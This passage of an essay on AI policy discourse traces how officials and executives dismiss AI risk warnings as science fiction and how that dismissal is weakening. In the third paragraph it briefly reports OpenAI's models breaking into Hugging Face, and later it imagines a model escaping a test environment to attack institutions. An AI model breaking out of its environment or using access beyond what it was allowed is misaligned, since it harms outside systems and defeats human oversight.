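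David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, was still drawing the contrast with fiction in 2025, when he said the future to worry about was that of *1984* and not *The Terminator*. He meant AI that distorts the truth for political ends. He gave laws against algorithmic discrimination as an example of what could lead there, since companies might alter their models' answers to comply. Crawford had set killer robots aside in 2016 to focus on discrimination, but Sacks did so to attack the laws that resulted from that focus.

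Companies still use the contrast too. In January 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained that respected people had done great damage by spreading doomsday stories out of science fiction. Like Giannandrea and Socher before him, he sold the product that the stories made people fear. Nvidia and five other companies have nevertheless agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026).

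Dismissing warnings as science fiction works less well now because some of them come from the people building the systems, and because some of the behaviour they describe is on record. An official who had read about OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face in July 2026 could still argue that the damage was small or that better security would have prevented it, but it would have been silly to call it a film plot. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, November 2026), the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction and proposed an international agreement on human oversight, disclosure of incidents and independent checks.

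Opponents of new rules have therefore questioned the motives of those who propose them. When Amodei published the November plan, Sacks called it "regulatory capture", meaning that a company wanted rules to protect it from competitors (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). AI ethics researchers had made much the same accusation in 2023, but they wanted stricter rules that the companies had not written, while Sacks was opposing rules that the companies had asked for. The suspicion is reasonable in either case, since Anthropic would gain from some regulations, but it does not settle whether a waiting period between models is a good idea.

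In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make a sceptical case without dismissing advanced AI scenarios as science fiction. They accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they doubt that this must end in superintelligence, and they expect AI's effects to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the models can do. They therefore recommend reforming institutions and making society more resilient, which they consider the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

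Much of this would help whether or not superintelligence is coming, as the White House said of its own policies in 2016. A hospital that can keep working when its computers fail is better prepared for a criminal attack, a faulty update or an escaped AI agent. The argument is weaker for dangers that could arrive before organisations have changed. A model that breaks out of a test environment needs only a connection and a weakness in someone's software to attack an institution, and slow-moving institutions are easier to attack. Even so, safety and fairness researchers can both dispute this position on its evidence, which was hardly possible when the dismissal was a joke about overpopulation on Mars.

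Officials used to avoid the word "superintelligence", but in September 2026 an executive order directed American federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", as the law firm Arnold & Porter (November 2026) explained in *What's In A Name?*. The order left the legal definition of AI unchanged, so the new name applies to a program that ranks job applicants as well as to the superintelligent machine that Bostrom described.
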